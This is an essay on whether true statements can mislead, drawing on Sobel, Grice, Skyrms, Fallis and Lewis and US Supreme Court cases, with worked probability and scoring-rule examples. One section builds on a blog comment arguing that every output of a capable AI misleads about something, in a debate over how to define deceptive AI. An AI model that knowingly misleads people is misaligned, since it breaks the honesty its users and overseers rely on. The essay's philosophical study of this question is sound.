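# Whether people can be told the truth without being misled, and whether claims should be judged true or false or by degree

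## What it means to tell the truth, to mislead and to deceive

A speaker who says only true things can still leave a listener believing something false. Philosophers of language study how that happens, economists model it as a game between someone who knows a fact and someone who doesn't, and judges have to decide which cases the law should punish. The first question is whether anyone can avoid the problem. A person describing a complicated matter has to choose which truths to state (selection) and how much weight to give each, compared with its weight in the matter itself (proportion), and every choice may leave somebody wrong about something. The second question is whether a scale of quality would be a better way to judge claims than the usual verdicts of "true" and "false".

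Suppose a doctor has one minute to tell a patient about a drug that relieves pain in 80 of every 100 patients and causes a serious bleed in 5. There is more to know, such as how long the relief lasts and who is most likely to bleed. The doctor says, "This drug relieves pain in 80 of 100 patients," and spends the rest of the minute on when to take it. The statement is true, but the patient goes home thinking the drug is safe.

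### Lies, truths and the whole truth

The economist Joel Sobel has put the basic terms into exact form. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, starts from the set of all the ways the world might be, which he calls states. The speaker knows which state is the actual one. Every message with an accepted meaning amounts to the claim that the actual state is somewhere in a certain group of states. Then:

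- the message is a lie if the actual state is outside the group;
- the message is true if the actual state is inside it;
- the message is the whole truth if the group contains the actual state and nothing else.

Suppose that only two things about the drug matter, that the relief rate could be 40, 60 or 80 in 100, and that the bleed rate could be 1, 5 or 10 in 100. That makes nine states. The doctor's sentence leaves three of them standing, one for each bleed rate, and the actual state is among the three, so the sentence is true but not the whole truth. Adding "and causes a serious bleed in 5" would make it the whole truth. "Only 1 in 100 patients bleeds" would be a lie. (The whole truth is this cheap only because the model has nine states.)

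Sobel represents what the patient believes as a probability for each state, and he calls the belief accurate only if the actual state gets probability 1. A patient who starts with no idea gives each of the nine states 1/9. If she takes the doctor's sentence literally and reads nothing more into it, she rules out six states and gives 1/3 to each of the other three. Sobel calls such a listener credulous. Her belief is now much better than it was, but it is still inaccurate by his standard, as a credulous listener's belief must be whenever she hears less than the whole truth.

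Many patients would go further and assume that the doctor would have mentioned a serious risk if there were one. Suppose the patient therefore assigns a probability of 0.9 to the lowest bleed rate and 0.05 to each of the other two. The doctor's single sentence was true, but it moved her away from the truth, because she now gives the actual state a probability of 0.05, less than half of what she gave it before.

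Real speakers, unlike Sobel's, can be wrong about the facts, and then whether they are lying depends on what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. A prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, so he is lying, even though the comrade happens to be in the cemetery. The traditional definition in that entry also requires the speaker to intend that the listener believe the statement. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* lists some assurance to others that the statement is true among the conditions that together make it a lie. Sobel's informal definition includes neither condition and counts any statement that the speaker believes to be false as a lie. An experiment by Coleman and Kay, which Sobel describes,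 gives his definition some support. They gave people eight stories covering every combination of whether the statement was false, whether the speaker thought it was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The speaker's belief had the most influence on whether people called the statement a lie.

### Misleading, half-truths and deceiving

To mislead is to leave a listener with a less accurate belief about something. A speaker can do this without saying anything false or intending to mislead. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul turns up expecting a talk about C. S. Lewis.

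In *Thompson v. United States* (March 2025), the US Supreme Court had to distinguish false statements from misleading ones. Thompson's lawyer said at oral argument, according to Rev's transcript, that whether a statement is false depends on the objective facts, while whether it is misleading depends on what a reasonable hearer understands. The Court held that the federal false-statement law in the case does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Mayer Brown's *The Supreme Court Continues Its Recent Trend of Rejecting DOJ's Broad Reading* (2025) quotes the Court's example of a surgeon who truthfully assures a patient that he has performed the operation a hundred times, but leaves out that all but one of those patients died. According to Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements From False Statement Liability*, Justice Jackson had offered the reverse case at the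 argument. Her surgeon has done 100 operations but says 10, which she called false but not misleading. In the broad sense, this answer does mislead the patient about the surgeon's experience. Presumably her point was that it doesn't make him look better than he is. It helps to ask what a statement misleads about, since the first surgeon's claim is accurate about the number of operations but misleading about their results.

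In legal terms, the doctor with one minute who praises the drug's relief but leaves out the bleed has told a half-truth. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), which concerned a company that stored high-sulphur fuel oil and did not discuss a coming international cap on sulphur in its public offering documents. The Court held that the securities rule at issue covers half-truths, which "state the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out a critical qualification. The rule does not cover pure omissions, where the speaker says nothing and nothing gives the silence a special meaning. JD Supra's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* quotes the Court's example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. If he doesn't tell his parents about it, that is a pure omission, but if he tells them he had dessert,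 that is a half-truth. Similarly, a doctor who never brings up the drug has made a pure omission.

Deceiving someone is misleading them in a way that counts as a wrong or an exploitation, and people disagree about what makes it count. Many philosophers say it is intention. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia, to deceive is to intentionally cause a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, adds that the deceiver must supply the evidence from which the listener draws the wrong conclusion, and that this evidence can be a true remark. For example, an estate agent says that the parquet shines brightly, hoping the customer will infer that it is good parquet. The US Federal Trade Commission, in the guidelines Sobel discusses, uses three conditions, none of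 which refers to intention. It asks whether a practice misleads, whether it would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, and whether the effect is material. So a doctor who misleads a patient only because time ran out has not deceived the patient on the traditional definition, but may well have on the Commission's. Sobel himself compares the belief a message produces with the beliefs that other available messages would have produced.

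A person can also lie without misleading anyone. Sobel points out that if everyone who writes a letter of recommendation exaggerates, and every reader knows by how much, the letters contain lies but the readers still form accurate beliefs.

### How listeners hear more than the words

The standard analysis of the patient's inference from the doctor's silence about bleeding comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that listeners treat talk as a cooperative effort and expect speakers to follow certain maxims, which he sorted into four categories. The maxims of Quantity are to give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. The maxims of Quality are not to say what one believes is false or lacks evidence for. The only maxim of Relation is "Be relevant", and the maxims of Manner are to be clear, brief and orderly.

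In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing by a stopped car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage was open, or at least might be, and had petrol to sell. Nothing suggests that he is refusing to cooperate, so the driver can infer that he thinks the garage may be open. Grice calls what the remark conveys beyond its words an implicature. If the passer-by knew that the garage had closed down last year, his remark would still be true, but the driver would walk to a closed garage. Grice allows that what a speaker says may be true and what he implicates false, because the implicature comes from the act of saying it. He also warns that a speaker who quietly violates a conversational maxim is liable to mislead.

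Grice's notion of implicature is a little narrower than everyday inference, since the speaker has to expect that the listener can work the implicature out. A hurried doctor may not expect this, but the patient will draw the inference anyway. In a broader sense, "implicature" can stand for whatever a listener infers, beyond the words, from the fact that someone said them.

The doctor faces a clash of maxims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that such clashes are common. Grice gives a mild example in which a man is asked where a friend lives and answers "Somewhere in the South of France", because anything more exact would go beyond what he knows. The doctor knows enough, but being as informative as the patient needs conflicts with being brief. Saying too much can also mislead. Grice observes that listeners may take surplus information to have some particular point,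 so a doctor who mentions one very rare side effect can make the patient think it is the one to worry about.

A speaker can cancel an implicature. "There are serious risks I don't have time to go through" stops the patient from concluding that there are none, though she still doesn't know what they are.

### Four things that come in degrees

If "true" is too coarse a verdict on the doctor's minute, an obvious alternative is to grade it, though people may mean quite different things by grading a claim.

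Credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. A patient may be 0.8 sure that a drug will relieve her pain. If there is an agreed test for relief, the claim is either true or false, and in a month she will know which. Until then, she is unsure because she lacks information.

Degrees of truth concern vague words. Suppose the drug takes 50 minutes to work, everybody knows this, and the doctor says it works quickly. No further measurement will settle whether 50 minutes is quick. Someone who believes in degrees of truth might call the doctor's sentence 0.6 true without having any doubt about the drug.

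Truthlikeness is how close a claim comes to the whole truth, even if the claim is false. "It relieves pain in 79 of 100 patients" and "It relieves pain in 30 of 100" are both false, but the patient who hears 79 is much better off because 79 is closer to the true figure. Sobel's main definitions don't capture this difference, since they treat every state other than the actual one alike. He also sketches an alternative that counts a belief divided between the true state's two nearest neighbours as closer to the truth than one divided between states two steps away.

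The quality of an account depends on its accuracy, coverage and proportion. A leaflet might contain forty true sentences, 39 about side effects that occur in one patient in 100,000 and the last about a bleed that occurs in 5 in 100. Its accuracy would be perfect and its coverage excellent, but its proportion would be terrible, even though no single sentence was at fault.

An ordinary phrase like "mostly true" can mean that the speaker is fairly confident, that a word in the claim only arguably applies, that the claim is slightly off, or that the account is good but incomplete. A listener often can't tell which the speaker means.

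### Scoring a stated probability

Credence is the easiest of these to grade, because we eventually learn who was right. A scoring rule is a formula that grades stated probabilities against what turned out to be true. The quadratic rule, or Brier score, is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability of an event and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic rule is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the speaker gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both, and 0 is perfect.

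Suppose the doctor states a probability of relief for each of many patients, and 80 in 100 get relief. The table shows averages over all the patients.

| Stated probability | Quadratic: relief | Quadratic: no relief | Quadratic: average | Log: relief | Log: no relief | Log: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
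| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Under both the quadratic and logarithmic scoring rules, a doctor who believes a treatment has a 0.8 chance of working expects her best score from saying 0.8, so she has no reason to overstate or understate it. If she instead says "it will work", her expected score under the quadratic rule is the same as for an overcautious 0.6, but under the logarithmic rule a single failure gives her an infinitely bad score that no number of successes can offset.

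The logarithmic rule also measures the patient's loss of accuracy, with lower scores being better. Before the doctor spoke, the probability of 1/9 she gave to the actual state scored 2.20. Taking the sentence literally would have improved her score to 1.10, but the inference she drew from the doctor's silence worsened it to 3.00.

The doctor's score reflects none of this, because a scoring rule applies only to the probabilities a speaker states. A doctor who gives a 0.8 probability of relief and never mentions bleeding gets the same score on relief as a colleague who gives that probability and also gives one for bleeding.

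Whether speakers can avoid misleading bears on the choice between two-valued claims, which people assess only as true or false, and graded claims, which they state or assess on a scale. The doctor's sentence is judged true whether the patient ends up informed or misled. The case for a scale is stronger if every message misleads about something, because "true" then always leaves out something the listener would want to know. It is weaker if speakers can avoid misleading by choosing better messages, since the fault was then in the choice. Even if every message misleads, a scale helps only if it grades the thing that went wrong. Attaching 0.8 to the claim about relief doesn't tell the patient about the bleed that the doctor left out. Coverage and proportion are properties of everything the doctor says in the minute, and a listener could grade the whole minute for both while still calling each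 sentence in it simply true or false.

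## The case that every message misleads about something

The doctor with one minute could have picked a better sentence than the one about pain relief. A more radical claim is that any sentence a speaker picks, including the best one available, will leave the listener wrong about something.

Informal versions of this idea are easy to find. The journalist Lucien Price recalled the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead saying "There are no whole truths. All truths are half-truths", and adding that the trouble comes from treating them as whole. *Alfred North Whitehead on Half-Truths* traces the remark to page 14 of Price's *Dialogues of Alfred North Whitehead*. It is uncertain whether Whitehead used those words, because Price wrote the conversations down from memory at least two days later and the book came out in 1954, after Whitehead's death, according to Brian Henning in the Whitehead Research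 Project's *Revisiting Lucien Price’s Dialogues* (2020). Price claimed that Whitehead had read and approved the records, but Henning found only Price's word for that.

In chapter 8 of *Irrationality* (2019), quoted on the site WIST, the philosopher Justin E. H. Smith writes that the whole truth "would be an infinite concatenation of mostly irrelevant facts". Adding more facts can even backfire, as when someone arguing against factory farming describes the de-beaking of chickens in such detail that the listener stops listening. Smith says people therefore tell carefully crafted stories, even when their moral purpose is to tell the truth.

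Both remarks are about what messages lack, and a message can lack a great deal without misleading anybody. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, quote with approval the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's line that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth". Further argument is needed to show that incomplete messages mislead their listeners.

### The argument in steps

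Most of this case comes from a reader's comment on a blog post about AI safety. In the post, *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI*, Byrnes (2024) defined an AI as deceptive if it deceives a person "by knowingly providing them with false or misleading information". The reader replied that this would make every output of a highly capable AI deceptive, because "all behavior misleads about something". Whatever the AI says, somebody's beliefs about something will almost certainly become less accurate, and a capable enough AI will predict some of those changes. The same reasoning applies equally well to a human speaker who knows a lot about the subject and the audience.

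With Smith's point about length and Grice's about inference added, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every message is finite.
2. A finite message leaves some truths out.
3. Listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker says and from what the speaker leaves out.
4. Some of these conclusions are false, or at least make something false seem likelier than before.
5. A well-informed speaker can foresee some of them.
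6. So a well-informed speaker who says anything knowingly misleads the listener about something.

### A proof with four states

One part of this argument is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a car won't start, and the driver thinks four faults equally likely:

- A: the starter motor
- B: the alternator
- C: a fuse
- D: the fuel pump

A mechanic checks the fuse and the pump, finds nothing wrong with them, and says, "It's the starter motor or the alternator." In fact it's the starter motor, so what he says is true. The driver is a credulous listener, in Sobel's sense. Her new probability for the alternator is

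P(B given "A or B") = P(B) / (P(A) + P(B)) = (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2.

There is nothing wrong with the alternator, and a true statement has just doubled the probability she gives to its being the problem. If we grade her belief about the alternator alone with the quadratic rule, her score worsens from 0.06 to 0.25. (Her scores on the other three faults all improve.)

The result doesn't require four states or equal probabilities. Let *G* be the set of states that a true message leaves open, and let P(*G*) be the total probability the listener gave those states beforehand. A credulous listener drops every state outside *G* and divides the probability of each state inside it by P(*G*). If the message rules out anything she thought possible, P(*G*) is less than 1, so the division raises every nonzero probability in *G*. If the message is also less than the whole truth, *G* contains at least one false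 state, and every false state in *G* that she had given some probability becomes more probable.

The doctor's sentence about relief did the same to the two false states it left open. A true message avoids misleading people only if it tells the whole truth or rules nothing out.

The more informative a message is, the more it misleads, until it tells the whole truth. If a detective truthfully narrows 100 equally likely suspects down to two, the probability that the remaining innocent suspect is guilty rises from 1/100 to 1/2. When the detective names the culprit, that probability drops to 0.

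### Skyrms on misleading and deceptive signals

The philosopher Brian Skyrms based a definition of misleading on this kind of movement. His book *Signals* (2010) studies games in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and then acts. Skyrms wanted a theory that would cover fireflies and even bacteria, so he left out beliefs and intentions and considered only how a signal changes the probabilities of states.

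Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, sets out his measure. The information that a signal *M* carries in favour of a state *S* is

log₂ P(*S* given *M*) − log₂ P(*S*).

This figure is positive if the signal makes the state more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. Skyrms says a signal misleads if the figure is positive for some false state or negative for the true one. The mechanic's remark misleads because it carries log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/4) = 1 bit in favour of the alternator, and the detective's misleads because it carries about 5.6 bits in favour of an innocent person.

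Together with the proof, this definition implies that ordinary partial truths are misleading. If your keys are in the bedroom, "Your keys are upstairs" is true, but it also raises the probability that they are in the bathroom. By this definition, anyone who narrows down a question without settling it misleads, however helpful the answer. Fallis and Lewis reject the definition because they don't see how ruling out a false possibility could take anyone further from the truth.

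Still, there is some reason to consider the probabilities of false states, because a signal can make the true state seem more likely and still send someone the wrong way. In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Zack Davis's first attempt at a definition counted a signal as misleading only if it lowered the probability of the true state, and a reader answered with a counterexample. Someone is searching for an object that is equally likely to be in the north, east, south or west. She knows that two thirds of the witnesses she might meet want to help her and one third want to hinder her. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". She reasons that either a helpful witness is telling her the truth or a hostile one is sending her the opposite way. So she gives north a probability of 1/3, up from 1/4, but she gives south 2/3 and walks south.

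The probability of the true state has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, yet the witness has plainly fooled her. Her logarithmic score improves from 1.39 to 1.10, because it depends only on the probability of the true state, but her quadratic score, added up over the four directions, worsens from 0.75 to 0.89. Skyrms's test classes the message as misleading because the probability of south went up.

The female *Photuris* firefly, a favourite example of his, also misleads by his test. She imitates the mating signal of another species and eats the males that come. Davis gives made-up numbers for a similar case. Before any flash, a male assigns a probability of 1/3 to a mate being in the area, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing. If males have adapted to predators flashing too, a flash rules out "nothing" and doubles the other two probabilities, to 2/3 and 1/3. When the flash comes from a predator, it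 has therefore raised the probability of the false state "mate".

But the mechanic's remark changed the driver's probabilities in the same way, ruling out some states and doubling the probability of the rest. A definition that counts the firefly's signal as misleading, but not the mechanic's remark, must therefore depend on something besides the change in probabilities. In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis try to provide such a definition with a new account of a signal's content, on which the mimic does mislead.

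Skyrms himself separates them by defining deception. In the passage Fallis and Lewis quote, he calls misleading information deception if it is sent systematically and "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver". He measures both benefit and expense against what would have happened if the receiver had known the true state for certain.

His main example is a game with three states and three acts. Fallis and Lewis add a story about animals choosing where to mate. The female knows which of three types she is and sends a signal, and then the male chooses the place. Each cell of the table gives the female's payoff first and the male's second.

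| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-dwelling | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The three types are equally common. Land-dwelling and amphibious females send the same signal, which amounts to "I'm one of those two", and aquatic females send another. A male who gets the shared signal assigns probability 1/2 to each type. Dry land and water would each bring him 5 on average and the beach brings him 8, so he chooses the beach.

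Suppose the female is amphibious. Her signal raised the probability of a false state, "land-dwelling", from 1/3 to 1/2. If he had known her type, she would have got 2 and he would have got 10. Instead, she gets 10 and he gets 8. So on Skyrms's account she has deceived him, although what she conveyed was true.

Skyrms then described a variant in which every signal works like this, and he took it to refute Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible. Fallis's *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) replies that these signals only leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been. Even if Skyrms is right, he has shown only that a game in which every signal deceives is possible, not that every message people send deceives.

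### How far each premise holds

Messages are finite, but whether a finite message must leave truths out depends on what it is about. If a traveller asks which platform her train leaves from and the clerk says "4", the clerk has told her the whole truth about which platform it is. The premise that every message leaves truths out holds only if the states describe everything there is to know, as they do in Smith's endless list.

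This widening has a drawback. Suppose the traveller also doesn't know the train driver's name, which is Susan. "Platform 4" raises the probability that the train leaves from platform 4 and Colin is driving it. That combination is false, so the clerk has misled her about something. But she is no more inclined than before to think that the driver is called Colin. The combination became more probable only because its true half did.

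The credulous patient is in the same position. She came to think two false states more likely: "80 in 100 get relief and 1 in 100 bleeds" and "80 in 100 get relief and 10 in 100 bleed". But her probability that only 1 in 100 bleeds was 1/3 both before and after the doctor spoke, so the doctor hadn't misled her about bleeding.

The more suspicious patient drew a false conclusion about bleeding from the doctor's silence. Her case depends on the premise that listeners draw conclusions from omissions. Grice gives good grounds for that premise, but it holds only for some listeners and some silences. A patient who knows that hurried doctors leave things out may conclude nothing, and a doctor can cancel the implicature. The arithmetic holds for every message that narrows the possibilities without settling which is true, but the result may be no worse than in Colin's case. Inferences from silence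 can do serious harm, but listeners may not make them. An argument that uses the arithmetic to show that misleading is unavoidable, and the patient to show that it matters, therefore switches from one kind of misleading to another.

The premise about false conclusions also has a weaker and a stronger reading. The driver who gives a probability of 1/2 to the alternator being broken doesn't believe that it is broken, but she takes the possibility more seriously than she should. Fallis and Lewis think that a shift in probabilities can be enough to mislead someone. Their example is a big bet at poker, which may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand but may create enough doubt to make him fold. That seems right, so we can't dismiss the weaker reading just because no outright false belief results.

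Even so, the weaker reading has exceptions if we hold the set of states fixed. The proof covers messages that rule states out, but some messages only change how likely the states are. Suppose the patient gives 1/3 to each of the three bleed rates, and the doctor says that the evidence points towards 5 in 100, but not conclusively. She moves to 0.6 for that rate and 0.2 for each of the others. Her probability for the true rate has gone up and her probabilities for both false ones have gone down, so the doctor has told her less than the whole truth without misleading her about the bleed rate, even by Skyrms's test. To find something he did mislead her about, we have to combine the bleed rate with another question he left open, as with Colin.

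On the stronger reading, every message produces some outright false belief. The reader who commented on Byrnes's post called it "essentially guaranteed" that a person will move away from the truth about something, but didn't argue for it. A rough calculation somewhat supports the claim for long messages. If a message gives a listener 100 new beliefs, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 new beliefs it is over 99%. A textbook or a long medical briefing might well produce that many, though a short answer like "Platform 4" presumably doesn't.

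A speaker can know that a message will mislead without knowing how. The mechanic knows that only one of the two parts has failed, but not which one, so he can be sure that his remark will make the driver more suspicious of a working part. He can't correct the error because he can't tell her which part that is. The doctor could easily have guessed that the patient would take his silence about bleeding as good news, and one more sentence would have fixed it. Both "knowingly mislead" in some sense, but only the doctor could have foreseen a particular mistake and prevented it.

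If only knowing misleaders count, though, a speaker can escape blame by taking care not to find out what listeners will conclude. For this reason, the comment on Byrnes's post calls "knowingly" a loophole for self-deception, wilful ignorance and negligence.

### From misleading to deceiving

Even if every well-informed speaker knowingly misleads listeners about something, it doesn't follow that every such speaker deceives them. That conclusion needs the further premise that knowingly misleading a person about anything at all is enough to wrong or exploit them. The example of the honest mechanic makes this premise hard to believe. He knew that telling the driver what he had found would raise the probability she gave to something false, but he told her anyway, as she would have wanted.

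The commenter on Byrnes's post doesn't accept the further premise either. The commenter was showing that a definition of deception was wrong because it covered everything, and adds that requiring a listener to be misled about everything would be no better, because then nothing would qualify. The commenter thinks the ordinary notion of deception depends on motive, so a teacher who simplifies to help a student doesn't deceive, while one who simplifies to manipulate does. The commenter concludes that since misleading is unavoidable, we can only hope to rule out the malign kind.

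Intending an effect is more than foreseeing it. A doctor who prescribes the drug to 100 patients foresees that about 5 will have a serious bleed, but he clearly doesn't intend the bleeds. In the same way, a speaker can foresee that listeners will get something wrong without wanting them to.

Skyrms's requirement that the sender benefit also separates misleading from deceiving, without mentioning motives. The honest mechanic gains nothing from the driver's uncertainty, so his remark misleads by Skyrms's test but doesn't deceive. A second mechanic might know that the fault is in the starter motor and say the same words, hoping that she will pay him to replace both parts. If she does, he is better off than if she had known the truth, and she is worse off. If he does this regularly, Skyrms and nearly everyone else would call it deception, although the words and their effect on her probabilities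 are the same as before. The argument from finite messages applies equally to both mechanics, so it can't explain why only one of them deceives.

Benefit is an imperfect sign of exploitation, though. Martínez returns to the mating game and describes an arrangement halfway between the females' best and the males' best. Land-dwelling females signal "beach" 70% of the time and "dry land" 30%, amphibious females signal "water" 70% of the time and "beach" 30%, and aquatic females always signal "water". The males go where the signal indicates. When an amphibious female signals "beach", the male's probability for her true type falls from 0.33 to 0.30, and his probability that she lives on land rises to 0.70. She gets 10 instead of 2 and he gets 8 instead of 10, so this is deception on Skyrms's account. Martínez finds it awkward to say that she is manipulating him, because a team trying to be fair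 to both sides could have chosen the whole arrangement. If he is right, a sender can gain by misleading a receiver at his expense on one occasion without exploiting him, because the same arrangement benefits him on others.

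## The case that a speaker can always avoid deceiving

Even if every message leaves somebody wrong about something, speakers may be able to avoid deceiving anyone. Three defences of this view use different tests for deception: what the speaker was trying to do, whether the listener came closer to the truth overall once her errors are added up, and how what the speaker said compares with what else he could have said. By all three tests, the mechanic who told the driver that her starter motor or her alternator had failed did not deceive her, since he told her all he knew. The tests give different results for the doctor who praised a drug without mentioning the bleeding.

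### What the speaker was trying to do

A physics teacher tells a class that electrons circle the nucleus of an atom as planets circle the sun. A man selling magnetic bracelets tells his customers the same thing, hoping they will believe that his magnets can pull stray electrons back into orbit. Physicists gave up this picture long ago, and both speakers know it is false. Still, most people would say that only the salesman is manipulating his listeners. The reader who commented on Byrnes's post attributed this kind of difference to motive.

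But under the traditional definition, a teacher who wants her class to believe in the orbits is a deceiver even if her motive is kind, because the definition depends only on what she intends them to believe, not on why.

A better explanation of the teacher's innocence may be that she is open about simplifying, or soon will be, while the salesman depends on his customers never finding out. Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, points out that science teachers often tell pupils that a newer theory has replaced the one they are learning, or plan to tell them later. Pupils also come to expect that what they learn at school isn't strictly true. If the teacher hoped that her pupils would believe in the orbits all their lives, her innocence would be much less clear.

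The intention account has trouble with negligence. Suppose the doctor never wondered what the patient would make of his silence about bleeding. On this account he didn't deceive her, because he didn't intend her to think the drug was safe, but she is as mistaken as if he had planned it. A defender can reply that carelessness is a different fault from deceit. That seems fair to the doctor, but it still lets speakers avoid the charge of deceit by choosing not to think about their listeners.

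Self-deception raises a similar problem. A drug company's salesman who has talked himself into believing that bleeds are rare can tell doctors so with a clear conscience. He isn't deceiving them, because he doesn't know that it's false. To have deceived himself, on the traditional definition, he would have had to intend to make himself believe something he knew was false, which is hard to do all at once. Sobel avoids this problem by treating the listener as a later version of the speaker, who may want different things. This fits quite well with someone who sets her watch ten minutes fast to catch her train tomorrow, but not with the salesman, who changed his mind bit by bit.

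Suppose a doctor doesn't mention that a drug can cause bleeding, because he thinks the patient needs it and would refuse it if she knew. His motive is good, but he intends her to believe something false. By the traditional definition he deceives her, and that seems right, because he has taken the decision away from her. Sobel also allows that deception can protect the listener, as when a doctor holds back the details of a terminal diagnosis. Fallis and Lewis reject harm to the listener as a condition of deception, partly because people tell white lies to spare each other embarrassment or upsetting news.

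Fallis and Lewis think the purpose of requiring intention is to exclude accidents. Fireflies have no intentions, but if a sender benefits from misleading, and the benefit explains why it keeps sending the signal, then the misleading is not an accident either. Not every benefit rules out an accident, though. In one of their games, a sender gets 4 from a misleading signal and would have gotten 0 from a receiver who knew the truth, so she benefits by Skyrms's test. But she would have gotten 12 from another signal, which tells the receiver nothing, so she may have sent the misleading one by mistake.

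### What the speaker expects

One proposal drops intention and considers only what the speaker expects to happen. On this view, a statement is deceptive if the speaker expects it to make the listener more surprised to learn the truth, as the speaker understands the truth. If the listener gave the true state a probability of *q*, her surprise is −ln *q*, which is also her logarithmic score. So a statement is deceptive if

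E[−ln *q*(true state) after the statement] > E[−ln *q*(true state) before it],

where E is an average over everything the speaker is unsure of, including what the listener is like.

Suppose the doctor doesn't know whether his patient will take his sentence literally or treat his silence about bleeding as good news. As before, her score goes from 2.20 to 1.10 if she takes him literally and to 3.00 if she treats his silence as good news. The average is above 2.20 only if he thinks there is more than a 58% chance that she will treat it as good news.

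The speaker's motives don't matter under this criterion, so a doctor who misleads a patient for her own good is still deceiving her. The criterion also works in a case where it would be wrong to define deceiving people as moving their beliefs away from one's own. Someone with strange heart symptoms might describe them to a cardiologist, expecting him to become confident of a diagnosis that she currently thinks unlikely. Her words will move his beliefs away from hers, so by the simpler definition she would be deceiving him. Under this criterion she isn't, because she expects him to end up closer to the truth.

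Self-deception still passes the test, because a salesman who believes that bleeds are rare expects doctors to be less surprised by the truth as he sees it. Negligence mostly passes too, since a speaker who hasn't thought about the listener has no expectations to average. The 58% threshold is also odd. A doctor who thinks there is an even chance that his patient will go home believing the drug is safe passes with an average surprise of 2.05, even though one more sentence would have removed the risk. He passes because the criterion compares what he said with saying nothing, rather than with the fuller statement he could have made.

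### Adding up the listener's errors

Fallis and Lewis show that Skyrms's test can give strange results. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and a passer-by turns over one cup and finds it empty. She has plainly learned something, but by Skyrms's test the result misleads her, because it raises the probability that the ball is under the other empty cup.

It gets stranger when evidence arrives in stages. Suppose the first of three states is the true one, and someone's probabilities change like this:

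| Stage | True state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After one piece of evidence | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| After another | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The first piece of evidence raises the probability of the second state, and the second piece raises that of the third, so each is misleading by Skyrms's test. Together they raise the probability of the true state and lower that of both others, which isn't misleading by anyone's test. Going from the middle row back to the top row would also count as misleading, because the probability of the third state would rise from 1/5 to 1/3.

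Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the listener's probabilities, taken together, less accurate. This answers most of the argument that every message misleads. The honest mechanic made the driver more suspicious of a working alternator, but the driver's quadratic score, added up over all four faults, improved from 0.75 to 0.50. Under the logarithmic rule, a true statement never misleads a credulous listener about the question as a whole, because it never lowers the probability she gives to the true state. The proposal doesn't clear the doctor of misleading the patient who took his silence as good news. Her score over the nine combinations of relief rate and bleed rate got worse under both rules (from 0.89 to 1.72 under the quadratic one).

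Fallis and Lewis accept an awkward consequence of the proposal in this paper. Once male fireflies have adapted to predators that imitate a mating signal, a predator's flash only rules out one possibility, just as turning over the third cup did. The flash doesn't mislead the males, so Fallis and Lewis call it sneaky rather than deceptive.

They also do not settle how to measure accuracy, and say that their argument does not depend on the choice between the logarithmic and quadratic rules. But under the quadratic rule, merely ruling out a false state can take someone further from the truth. Suppose a patient has a rare illness and gives it a probability of 0.1. She gives 0.5 to a common illness that she doesn't have, and 0.01 to each of forty others. Her doctor truthfully tells her that she has none of the forty.

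| | Her actual illness | The common illness | Each of the forty | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| After | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.79 | 1.39 |

The statement helped her by the logarithmic rule but misled her by the quadratic rule, which squares each error. When 0.4 of misplaced probability was spread over forty illnesses, it added only 0.004 to her error score. The statement moved most of that probability to the common illness, raising that illness's contribution to the score from 0.25 to 0.69. This increase outweighed the improvement on her actual illness, whose contribution fell from 0.81 to 0.69.

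The logarithmic verdict seems fairer to the doctor, because the patient thought the common illness five times as likely as her actual one before he spoke, and she still does. But if she starts treatment for any illness she thinks at least 80% likely, she will now start the wrong treatment. Whether the doctor took her further from the truth depends partly on whether being nearly sure of one wrong answer is worse than spreading her belief across many wrong answers.

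A worse problem arises under the logarithmic rule, where gains on one question can offset losses on another. The doctor who praised the drug improved his patient's score by 1.10 on pain relief and worsened it by 1.90 on bleeding. Suppose she also didn't know which of three colours the tablets were, and he added that they were blue. That would improve her score by another 1.10 and leave her 0.30 better off overall. By this measure, the doctor would have stopped misleading her just by mentioning the colour of the tablets, which nobody would accept. The errors need weights, because a patient cares much more about bleeding than about the colour of her tablets.

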